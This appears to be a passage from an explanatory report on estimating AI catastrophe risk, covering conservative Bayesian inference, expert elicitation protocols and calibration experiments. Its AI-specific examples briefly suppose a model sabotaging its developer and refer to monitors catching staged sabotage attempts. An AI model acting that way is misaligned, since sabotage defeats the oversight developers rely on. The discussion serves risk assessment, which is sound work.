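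In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues try to measure how closely tests match real driving. They divide driving into 32 combinations of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. They compare each combination's share of the tests with its estimated share of real driving, add up the absolute differences and halve the total. A result of 0.05 means no group of combinations is over- or under-represented by more than five percentage points. Because limited data leave the real shares uncertain, they use a range of priors and report a range of results.

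Even a small mismatch can be serious. If the tests leave out conditions that make up 5% of real driving, and the car fails once in 50 times in those conditions, those failures alone give an overall rate of 1 in 1,000. That equals the whole allowance in the worked example, and the tests would not reveal it. The comparison also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list, which would be a greater problem for a general-purpose AI model than for a car.

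Missing details in the records can also mislead an assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a safety monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. The worst-case calculation then requires roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore confidence if the log omits the kind of failure, but roughly 10 trillion if the log includes it. Under a weaker partial prior, which allows for the possibility that a good monitor almost never makes that kind of mistake, no number of further correct decisions is enough when the kind is known. An assessor with poorer records could therefore be more confident, despite using a supposedly conservative method. Its guarantee of conservatism applies only to the evidence and statistical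 model used in the calculation.

### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

Statisticians had studied sets of priors long before this. In robust Bayesian analysis, they calculate the lowest and highest answers that a set of priors allows, and the gap between them shows how much the choice of prior matters. In the worked example, confidence after 1,000 clean tests lies between 95.7% and 100%. The upper end is 100% because the expert's remaining 10% of probability might all lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which would still meet the limit. Conservative Bayesian inference keeps only the lower end, which is enough for deciding whether the evidence justifies approval. But a regulator who sees only that figure cannot tell how much of the remaining doubt comes from the evidence and how much from what the expert left unspecified.

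Imprecise probability represents uncertainty with ranges of probabilities. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads 5 times in 12 tosses. A Beta(3, 3) prior gives an estimated chance of heads of 44%. If each of the prior's two parameters can be anything from 2 to 4, the estimate ranges from 39% to 50% (the paper prints 48% for the upper end, but its formula gives 50%).

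Salako and Muhammad suggest also using such ranges for the expert's stated probabilities. An expert who could not defend exactly 90% in the worked example might say "between 80% and 95%". The worst case would use 80%, and confidence after 1,000 clean tests would be 90.8%. A range better reflects what the expert knows, but someone still has to justify the 80%.

### What the expert still has to supply

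The main objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that θ and ε still come from an expert. The method is conservative about whatever the expert does not specify, but it uses the expert's values for θ and ε unchecked. The table shows the effect of θ in the worked example.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 (θ) | Worst-case confidence in 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 99% |
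|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.1% | 5,100 |
| 80% | 90.8% | 3,560 |
| 90% | 95.7% | 2,660 |
| 99% | 99.6% | None |

If an expert puts prior confidence in a system at 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, then confidence after 1,000 clean tests comes out at almost 96% instead of 71%. The expert's 90% is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1 in the system's favour, and the tests multiply those odds by only about 2.5. Calling the result "worst-case" could hide how much of it comes from that one opinion.

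Barrett and colleagues cite interviews about safety cases in which practitioners questioned whether anyone can reliably turn qualitative information into a single figure. The one interviewee who favoured numerical methods had found that experts could give useful priors. Salako and Muhammad accept that the best way to elicit partial priors is still an open question.

The objection is correct, but the method still makes the expert's contribution much easier to check, because a reviewer has one main probability to question instead of a whole curve. The other number, ε, often matters less once it is well below the target. In the worked example, with θ kept at 90%, tightening ε from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 reduces the tests needed for 95% confidence only from 830 to about 750.

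The probability θ can also be based on historical records. Zhao et al. propose first asking how many similar systems that passed similar checks met their target after long use, then allowing for weaknesses in those records. A reviewer could ask to see the list of systems and argue about which ones belong on it. For a new kind of AI model, there may be very few similar systems whose true failure rates are known.

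## How structured elicitation protocols work

The way someone asks the engineer for a figure, such as the 90% in the worked example, can change the answer. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes an exercise in which about 180 people on his training courses estimated how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Half of them gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, then the probability that it was above 2 million. The other half answered in the reverse order. On average, those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both thresholds.

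An elicitation protocol is a set procedure for questioning experts, designed to limit common errors in their judgment. People's estimates stay too close to a number they already have in mind (anchoring). Experts also give too much weight to events they can easily recall (availability), and they tend to state ranges that are too narrow. When experts meet, junior people may defer to senior ones, and the wish to agree can make the whole group overconfident (groupthink).

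### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published the Delphi method in 1963. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer privately. The coordinator returns an anonymous summary of the answers, the experts revise their own, and the cycle repeats at least once. Anonymity is meant to stop senior or forceful people from swaying the others.

Delphi originally produced only estimates. The European Food Safety Authority adapted it to produce probability distributions by asking each expert for a plausible range, a median and quartiles. After the last round, the coordinator combines the experts' distributions with a formula, such as a simple average.

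The drawback is that experts can share little of what they know, and nobody is there to notice a misunderstanding. When the Authority first used its version, it emailed the experts detailed instructions, but their answers showed that they had either not read them or not fully understood them.

### SHELF

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which a facilitator brings together about four to eight experts, usually for a day. The facilitator avoids inviting anyone who would defer to another expert. Before the meeting, the organisers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier so that the experts don't rely on what they happen to remember. The experts practise on a training question and agree on an exact definition of the quantity they will estimate.

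They then answer privately, in a fixed order:

1. Each expert writes down a lower and an upper bound, wide enough that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value is just outside. An expert who would believe this has to widen the bounds.
2. The expert gives a median, a value that the true answer is equally likely to be above or below.
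3. The expert gives two quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts.

Starting with the extremes is meant to counter overconfidence. It also gives the expert an anchor on each side of the median, so that the two anchors' effects roughly cancel.

The outer bounds have no exact probability attached because O'Hagan doubts that people can tell 95% from "almost sure". He asked one small class how much time to allow for a drive to Heathrow Airport that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure would be enough, and others first gave a time they were almost sure would be enough. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. Many elicitations rely on 95% bounds.

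The facilitator next reveals the private answers and asks the experts to explain their differences, using the dossier. The facilitator then asks them to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing their answers and hearing the discussion, even if their own beliefs still differ. Usually, the facilitator picks three values, and the group agrees on the probability that the observer would give to the quantity being above or below each one. This change in the type of question is meant to keep the experts from haggling over a compromise between their medians. If the group ends up much more certain than the spread of private answers suggests, and the discussion doesn't explain why, the facilitator should suspect groupthink.

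Readers can judge whether a group's figure is defensible only if the written record includes the experts' reasons. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop for a British government project on the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in 2035. The group gave a 20% probability to a rise of more than 4%, although four of the five experts had privately put the probability at 25% or more. O'Hagan says the experts had reasons for the lower figure, but the record doesn't include them, and he accepts that readers will rightly wonder whether the figure was defensible.

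According to SHELF's website, even an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent elicitation by following the documentation carefully. In his article, however, O'Hagan treats the facilitator's expertise as no less important than the experts'.

### From quantiles to a distribution

Medians and quartiles are quantiles, values below which a stated share of the probability lies. A risk calculation usually needs a complete distribution, so software fits a standard curve to the elicited quantiles.

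Take the earlier claim that a developer would notice a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Suppose an expert estimates how many days this would take, with a median of 20 and quartiles of 10 and 36. One candidate is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve:

P(X ≤ x) = Φ((ln x − m) ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative probability for a standard bell curve, and m and σ set the curve's position and width. Two adjustable numbers can't match three answers exactly, so the software minimises the squared errors in the three probabilities. This gives m = 2.97 and σ = 0.95. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17.1 days fits about equally well.

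| Probability that it takes at most | Expert | Lognormal curve | Gamma curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | not asked | 14% | 16% |
| 10 days | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| 20 days | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| 36 days | 75% | 74% | 76% |
| 90 days | not asked | 94.6% | 98.5% |

The two curves nearly agree on the seven-day claim. But the chance of taking more than 90 days is 5.4% under one and 1.5% under the other, and the expert's answers don't favour either. Catastrophe estimates usually depend on the far end of the curve, so the choice of distribution family could affect them more than the expert's answers do.

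A facilitator can reduce this problem by telling the expert what the curve implies and inviting corrections. In O'Hagan's workshop, the experts rejected one curve because it was symmetrical. They then accepted a lognormal curve that ruled out a fall of more than 2%. That limit was not strictly realistic, but the curve was close enough for their purpose.

### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, the analyst scores the experts before deciding how much to rely on them. Working separately, the experts answer the real questions as well as seed questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. They usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each question. The method is meant to keep overconfident experts from influencing the result, however eminent they are.

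The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in them. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the actual shares s₁ to s₄. With N seed questions, the formulas are

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

T = 2N × I(s, p)

Calibration score = 1 − F(T)

F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes approximately how large T would get by chance for a perfectly calibrated expert. The calibration score is therefore roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly.

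Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions and five true answers fall in each of the four ranges. Each s is then 0.25, so I is 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45), or 0.511. T is 40 × 0.511, or about 20.4, and the calibration score is about 0.0001. The score is low because this expert's 90% ranges contained only half of the true answers. The table shows how quickly the score falls as more answers land outside the 90% ranges.

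| True answers in the four ranges | Inside the 90% ranges | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 18 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 16 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 14 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The score also depends on the number of questions. With only eight questions and two answers in each range, the expert would be just as overconfident but would score 0.04. In an example from TU Delft's online lesson *Computing calibration scores*, an expert whose 90% ranges miss three of ten answers still scores 0.19.

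An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score:

Information score = average over the questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

For each question, the analyst takes the interval that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. rₖ is the share of this interval that the expert's k-th range takes up. If the extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 40 and 60 has an information score of 0.56, and one who gives 30, 40 and 50 has a score of 1.15. Users of the method chose an information measure that changes slowly. According to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers a World Health Organization project on foodborne disease, even a twofold difference in information is very noticeable. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so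 they mostly determine the weights.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives it the best score on the seed questions. Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.62, 0.10 and 0.0001, and information scores of 0.56, 1.15 and 1.15. Even without a cut-off, they get about 75%, 25% and 0.02% of the weight.

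A large weight means only that an expert did better than the rest of the panel. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reanalysed a study of political violence in which all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001. The method still gave one of them 98% of the weight.

The weights can also depend on just a few questions. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) asked three specialists ten seed questions about motor neurone disease. One specialist scored so badly that the classical model gave them no weight. That specialist would have had the largest weight, 45%, without the four questions that asked for a number of cases per 100,000 people instead of a percentage. The unfamiliar scale may have caused the low score, since this specialist's views moved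 closer to the others' when the three met to discuss those questions.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts investigate the question and give private estimates, then see each other's estimates and discuss the differences with a facilitator's help. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst uses a formula to combine the second estimates. O'Hagan describes IDEA as a two-round version of Delphi that puts more emphasis on discussion.

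The discussion lets experts correct misunderstandings, such as a misread scale, and share evidence. Because they don't have to agree afterwards, they should feel less pressure towards groupthink than in a meeting that must produce one answer, though a forceful speaker can still influence the others. IDEA can also include seed questions and performance weighting. O'Hagan notes that published uses had not elicited formal probability distributions, although the protocol allows them.

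### SSHAC

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which designed a new process for using experts. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describes the current version of that process.

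SSHAC separates the experts who advocate a model from those who evaluate all the models. A proponent expert argues for a particular model, often their own, and must disclose its assumptions and limits. A resource expert presents data without recommending how to use it. The evaluators, called the Technical Integration Team, question both kinds of expert and decide which models to use and how much weight to give each. Proponents have no say in the weights. A team member may argue for their own model only after announcing the change of role, and must then return to judging it impartially. The team's leader must remove a member who repeatedly fails to be impartial.

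The more demanding studies have three workshops. At the first, the team identifies the important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents of rival models debate them. At the third, the team defends its own preliminary model. The NRC contrasts this with classical elicitation, which assumes that experts can already answer the questions when they arrive.

The team combines the models in a logic tree and gives each branch a weight. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 2,000. With weights of 70% and 30%, the average is about 1 in 4,500. Now suppose the team adds a model that puts the chance at 1 in 100, and gives it a weight of 5% as a courtesy. The average rises to about 1 in 1,400. The NRC therefore tells teams to leave out models they consider indefensible and document why, instead of including them with a low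 weight. This rule works best when specialists broadly agree on which models are defensible. In AI safety, they may disagree about that, and whoever decides which models to exclude could determine the result.

To discourage team members from working towards a desired answer, SSHAC also shows them early results only as ratios to a base case, so they can't tell whether the hazard will exceed what the sponsor's chosen plant design can withstand. An AI developer could similarly withhold the probability needed for release from the people estimating its leaf claims.

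A panel of independent experts reviews the study as it proceeds, which the NRC calls participatory peer review. The panel reviews the project plan, attends the workshops and comments in writing after each one, because a problem found only at the end might require redoing almost the whole study. The reviewers check that the team has considered all the relevant models and justified its choices, even if they would have chosen differently. The study counts as successful only if the panel confirms this in a closing letter, and even then the regulator can reject it.

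The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether the team has captured the full range of defensible views. The process would be unnecessary if such a test existed. The most thorough studies are slow and expensive, which may be reasonable for a nuclear site, but an AI developer might replace its model before the study is finished.

### Consensus or scored performance

O'Hagan's main objection to combining experts' distributions by formula is the question "Whose probability distribution is this?" A prior is supposed to be somebody's belief, but a weighted average of three experts may match nobody's. In SHELF, the final distribution is at least the belief of an imagined impartial observer. O'Hagan also thinks that experts who never talk can't learn from each other, which he considers the main benefit of bringing them together. No formula is obviously correct either, and he cites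 a proof that no fixed rule for combining distributions can meet two reasonable consistency requirements. He also considers it unwise to rely on 5th and 95th percentiles, because people judge them so badly.

Cooke and his followers treat combining experts more like an engineering problem, and they judge a combined distribution by how well it performs. Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee skill at stating uncertainty about it, so they want evidence of that skill before relying on anyone. They also distrust agreement as a goal. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, which applies the classical model to childbirth injuries, says committees and Delphi eliminate uncertainty by "forcing agreement". This criticism is unfair to probabilistic Delphi, which averages the experts' final distributions whether or not they agree. It is a more serious worry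 about SHELF, although SHELF has experts imagine an impartial observer to avoid this.

O'Hagan accepts that nobody can yet say which protocol is most accurate. He thinks Cooke and his colleagues have come closest to testing whole protocols, but their tests use seed questions, which may differ from the real questions. The next section examines some further evidence from controlled experiments.

For a safety argument, it also matters how easily an outsider can check the result. Anyone who has the experts' answers can recalculate Cooke's weights, whereas a SHELF consensus depends on a conversation that the reader didn't hear. But Cooke's weights depend on seed questions that the analyst chooses, and the motor neurone case shows how much that choice can matter. The two approaches can be combined, as when Williams and colleagues had their SHELF group answer the same seed questions so they could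 score the consensus too.

### Seed questions for AI risk

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so seed questions for AI risk have to be about related quantities. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer nobody knows when the experts respond but somebody will know later. Williams and colleagues likewise prefer predictions to questions about the past, and questions from the experts' own field to those from a neighbouring one. For AI risk, the options might look like this:

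| Type of question | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, same field | What share of a fixed set of software flaws will the next model manage to exploit? | The developer's staff may already have seen early results |
| Past fact, same field | What share of staged sabotage attempts did a monitor catch in last year's tests? | Experts may remember the answer |
| Prediction, neighbouring field | How many days will software companies take to fix the serious flaws reported next month? | AI developers may behave differently |
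| Past fact, neighbouring field | How often did chemical plants keep running after a failed safety check? | Furthest from the real question |

Test questions are easier to find in AI than in earthquake science because new models arrive every few months and many predictions can be scored quickly. General knowledge questions would be even easier to find, but Cooke and two colleagues reported in 1988 that experts' performance on them did not predict their performance on questions from their own field.

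The answers to many AI questions, however, share a common cause. If AI progresses faster than expected for six months, the true answers to most questions about model capabilities will be higher than expected, and that one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. Calleo shows that Cooke's score does not account for this dependence. In his simulations, it rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. He estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. If the 20 questions in the worked case were worth only 11 unrelated ones, his simplest correction would raise the expert's score from about 0.0001 to about 0.01.

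Adding more questions of the same type doesn't solve this. Calleo calculates that when every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones. Mixing questions about model capabilities with questions about monitoring, attackers and how companies behave would help more. Even then, if all the experts guess too low, the analyst can't tell from their answers alone whether they share a bias or the period was unusual.

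Experts' estimates are harder to check for rare events. With twenty seed questions, an analyst can check whether true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges too often, but cannot test a claim of 1 in 10,000. The analyst could ask about known rare events, such as accidents per million flights, to see whether the expert can work with small numbers. Such questions might have caught the trouble with cases per 100,000 in the motor neurone study. But estimating a recorded accident rate is very different from judging the chance of something that has never happened.

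Falconer, Frank and colleagues, in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe a similar difficulty with a company's new security system, which has no record of failures until somebody breaches it. Nobody can use an expert's track record to correct their bias if they have no past estimates to compare with the truth.

Seed questions are more useful for the individual steps of a risk model than for the final probability of catastrophe. An analyst could test an expert's estimates of how often attackers try, how often a monitor catches them and how quickly companies respond, and then weight the expert's estimates for those steps accordingly. A bad score would also be a good reason to distrust the expert's final probability, but a good score would be much weaker evidence for it, because the expert would have shown skill only with observable quantities.

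## Controlled tests of expert calibration and of elicitation methods

Psychologists test calibration by asking people questions whose answers the experimenter knows or will soon know. They have done this since the 1950s, at first mostly with students and later also with professional experts and thousands of volunteer forecasters.

### Ranges that are too narrow

In the classic 1969 experiment, described in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard Business School students for a median, quartiles and two extreme values for each of ten unknown quantities. The students already knew the basics of decision analysis. Half of the true answers should have fallen between the quartiles, but twice as many fell outside as inside, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*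 (2025).

The extreme values were worse. Alpert and Raiffa described them differently to four groups of students:

| Extreme values requested | True answers that should fall outside | True answers that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | No set figure | 38% |

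The second group had to give ranges with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of the truth falling beyond each end, a tenth of the chance the first group allowed. Its ranges should have been much wider, but the truth fell outside them almost as often. The truth fell outside the first group's ranges 23 times as often as it should have, and outside the second group's 200 times as often. The students seem to have had a general sense of "very unlikely" that barely changed with the probability they were given.

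Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed calibration research for the US Office of Naval Research in 1981. In their summary, which Daily Speculations reposted in *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), they report that 20% to 50% of true values usually fall outside people's 98% ranges, which should miss only 2%. People are also more overconfident on harder questions. Giving them data doesn't necessarily help. In a 1973 experiment, 31 people received historical figures with each of 14 questions, and their 98% ranges still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest historical figures as their range.

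Weather forecasters do much better. When the US Weather Bureau checked its rain forecasts for 1967–68, the probabilities for the nearest period differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only three percentage points. In two experiments, forecasters gave temperature ranges that were meant to have a 75% chance of being right. The temperature fell outside them 27% and 21% of the time, close to the ideal of 25%. It probably helps that forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether they were right, although the reviewers could not rule out that tomorrow's temperature is just easy to judge. Someone who estimates the chance that an AI model will sabotage its developer gets almost no such feedback.

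### Changing the question

People give better ranges when they consider each end separately. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a 2004 finding by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave a lower bound they were 90% sure the truth was above and an upper bound they were 90% sure it was below. The two methods should produce the same range. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue in a forum post that psychologists have overstated how overconfident people are. They cite an experiment in which 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a single range and 57% of the time when they gave separate bounds. This partly supports their argument, though 57% is still far below 80%.

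An even larger improvement came from giving people the values and asking for the probabilities. In 1975, Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards gave small groups of students 20 quantities to estimate. One group supplied values for set percentiles, and 34% of the true answers fell outside its 98% ranges. Another group gave probabilities for values the experimenters had chosen, such as the chance that Canada had more than 25 million people, and only 5% fell outside. Some of this gain may have come from hints, because an experimenter who knows the answer may choose values close to it. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) makes it less likely that hints explain the whole gain. In its two experiments, overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the chance that a range contained the answer, even though the same ranges had been overconfident when people produced them.

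These results are mildly encouraging for conservative Bayesian inference, in which an expert states how confident they are that a failure rate lies below a given limit. But the limit could anchor the expert's judgment, as the figure of 8 million did in O'Hagan's census exercise.

The order of questions also matters. SHELF asks for the extremes first to reduce overconfidence, but Selvidge (1975) found more overconfidence with that order. When people gave the extremes first, 16% of true answers fell outside their 98% ranges, compared with 8% when they gave the median and quartiles first. Her result may not apply to SHELF, because she asked about the preferences of a group of students and because SHELF's outer bounds have no exact probability attached. Still, SHELF's order needs better support than an argument that it should work.

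Asking people to check their probability ranges can backfire. Hession and McCarthy (1974) urged 37 graduate students to make sure that the range between their quartiles held half of the probability. Most of the students who adjusted their ranges made them narrower, and only 25% of the true answers fell inside.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a four-step question format on working scientists. The usual three-point format asks for a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and fixes the confidence level in advance, for instance at 80%. In the four-step format, experts give these three values first and then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. An analyst who needs an 80% range can rescale the answer. If an expert's best guess is 30 and they are 60% sure of a range from 20 to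 40, stretching both sides by a third gives about 17 to 43.

Speirs-Bridge and his colleagues ran three studies, two with 21 and 24 specialists in epidemiology and public health, and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. In the combined results, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, much better than in earlier research, though that research tested other people on other questions. The direct comparison between the two formats favoured the four-step question by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the real benefit could be large or close to nothing. The four-step question takes little enough effort to be worth using anyway.

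### Whether scoring experts improves the result

Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. Researchers still disagree about whether this is better than weighting everyone equally, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*.

Most of the evidence comes from a database at TU Delft, which Cooke and Goossens published in 2008. It held 45 studies that clients had commissioned from professionals, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. Another 33 studies followed between 2006 and March 2015. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate. In a typical panel, the best expert's calibration score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

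Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies. But this test used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favours performance weighting. A fair test would compare the two methods on the questions the client wanted answered, but analysts rarely learn those answers. Researchers instead use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest.

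Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on that question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, it would still do better in at least 9 of 14 studies about 21% of the time, so the result was inconclusive. His critics also say that he did not choose the studies at random.

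Colson and Cooke also argue that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast always shifts away from the outcome it is tested on.

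This example proves less than it seems to, because it assumes exactly five heads and five tails. Averaged over all possible runs of ten fair tosses, leaving out one toss correctly measures how well weights based on nine tosses predict a tenth. But Cooke's calibration score depends on a whole set of answers, so leaving out one question may not work as well there. Removing a single seed question can also change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

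Other researchers have divided the questions differently. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40. Some of their scores differ greatly from those Cooke and Goossens published, and nobody has fully explained why. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible division in 62 studies and found that performance weighting did significantly better. Performance weighting's median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, but those predictions reuse the same answers many times, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

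Colson and Cooke applied Eggstaff's approach to the 33 newer studies. When they used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting on calibration and information combined in 26 of the studies. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 1,000. Performance weighting's calibration score was only about 75% of equal weighting's, but its combined score was higher because its distributions were about twice as informative.

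This trade is less attractive for a safety argument than the combined score suggests, because someone deciding whether to release an AI system may prefer a wide range of risk estimates to a narrow one that misses the true risk slightly more often. Colson and Cooke reply that the loss of calibration is tiny compared with the differences between individual experts. That is a good argument against relying on a single unscored expert, but a weaker one against giving every expert on a panel equal weight.

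A later analysis suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require scoring the experts. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared ways of getting a single best estimate from a panel, using 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The baseline was an unweighted average of the experts' medians. Averaging their whole distributions equally and then taking the median improved on the baseline by 46%, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Asking experts for ranges therefore helps even when the risk model needs only one number. With ranges, an expert who gives a wide one has less influence on the combined median than an expert who gives a narrow one.

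### Luck or lasting differences between experts

Performance weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested the "random expert hypothesis", which holds that differences in experts' scores are due to luck. For each of 44 studies, they created 1,000 shuffled panels by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the experts. A made-up expert might have the second expert's answer to one question and the fifth expert's answer to the next. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should beat a shuffled panel's about half the time.

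In 37 of the 44 studies, the real panel beat more than half of its shuffled versions, which would happen by chance about three times in a million. The best real experts also tended to be better than the best made-up ones, and the worst real experts tended to be worse than the worst made-up ones. The evidence was weaker in the 17 studies that asked for five percentiles instead of three. For these, Marti and colleagues report a significant result for the average score but not for the spread of scores. Their study-by-study figures suggest the opposite, because the real panel was ahead on the average in only 11 of the 17 studies (plus one tie) but ahead on the spread in 13.

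This is good evidence that experts differ, but rejecting the random expert hypothesis does not also reject equal weighting, contrary to what Marti and colleagues say. An analyst can believe that some experts are better and still weight them equally, because ten seed questions may be too few to identify the better ones. The experts also answered all the questions in one elicitation, so the test cannot show whether the same people would do well a year later or on another subject. And if one mistaken belief affects several of an expert's answers, that expert will look consistently bad. Shuffling removes this pattern by dividing the expert's answers among several made-up experts.

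### Training and teams

Alpert and Raiffa also tried to train their students. After ten questions, they explained the results and urged two of the groups to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" On ten new questions, the share of true answers outside the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%. That is a substantial improvement for one lesson, but still more than ten times the 2% expected with good calibration.

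Calibration training on one kind of question may not improve calibration on others. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people became better calibrated on the task they practised, but improved only modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. A second experiment with only three training sessions found the same pattern. A more recent course for intelligence analysts mainly lowered their confidence and did not make them better at recognising which of their judgments were right. Lowering confidence still helps people who start out overconfident, but it would make an underconfident expert's calibration worse.

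The largest randomised trials come from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Its volunteers gave probabilities for world events and later received Brier scores. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved those scores by 6% to 11% over a control group in each of the four years, which would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19.

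Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that working in teams also made forecasts more accurate in the project's first two years. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons, but each gave a separate forecast, much as in the IDEA protocol. The project also put its most accurate forecasters into elite teams, which did better still, but this selection makes it harder to tell how much working together helped them.

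For AI safety, the tournament is the best evidence that a short course and structured discussion are worth the time. It is weaker evidence that they improve estimates of technical failure rates, because most of the volunteers were members of the public answering questions about politics. Part of the training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, which helps little with a kind of failure that has never occurred.

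### Probabilities near zero

Most of these experiments used questions with moderate probabilities, and the tournament questions had answers within months. Testing small probabilities this way takes far more questions. Suppose an expert assigns a 1% probability to each of 100 events whose true probability is 3%. About three will happen instead of one, and that difference could easily be luck. An analyst would need about 300 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting the error. If the expert said 1 in 10,000 and the truth was 3 in 10,000, the analyst would need about 30,000 questions.

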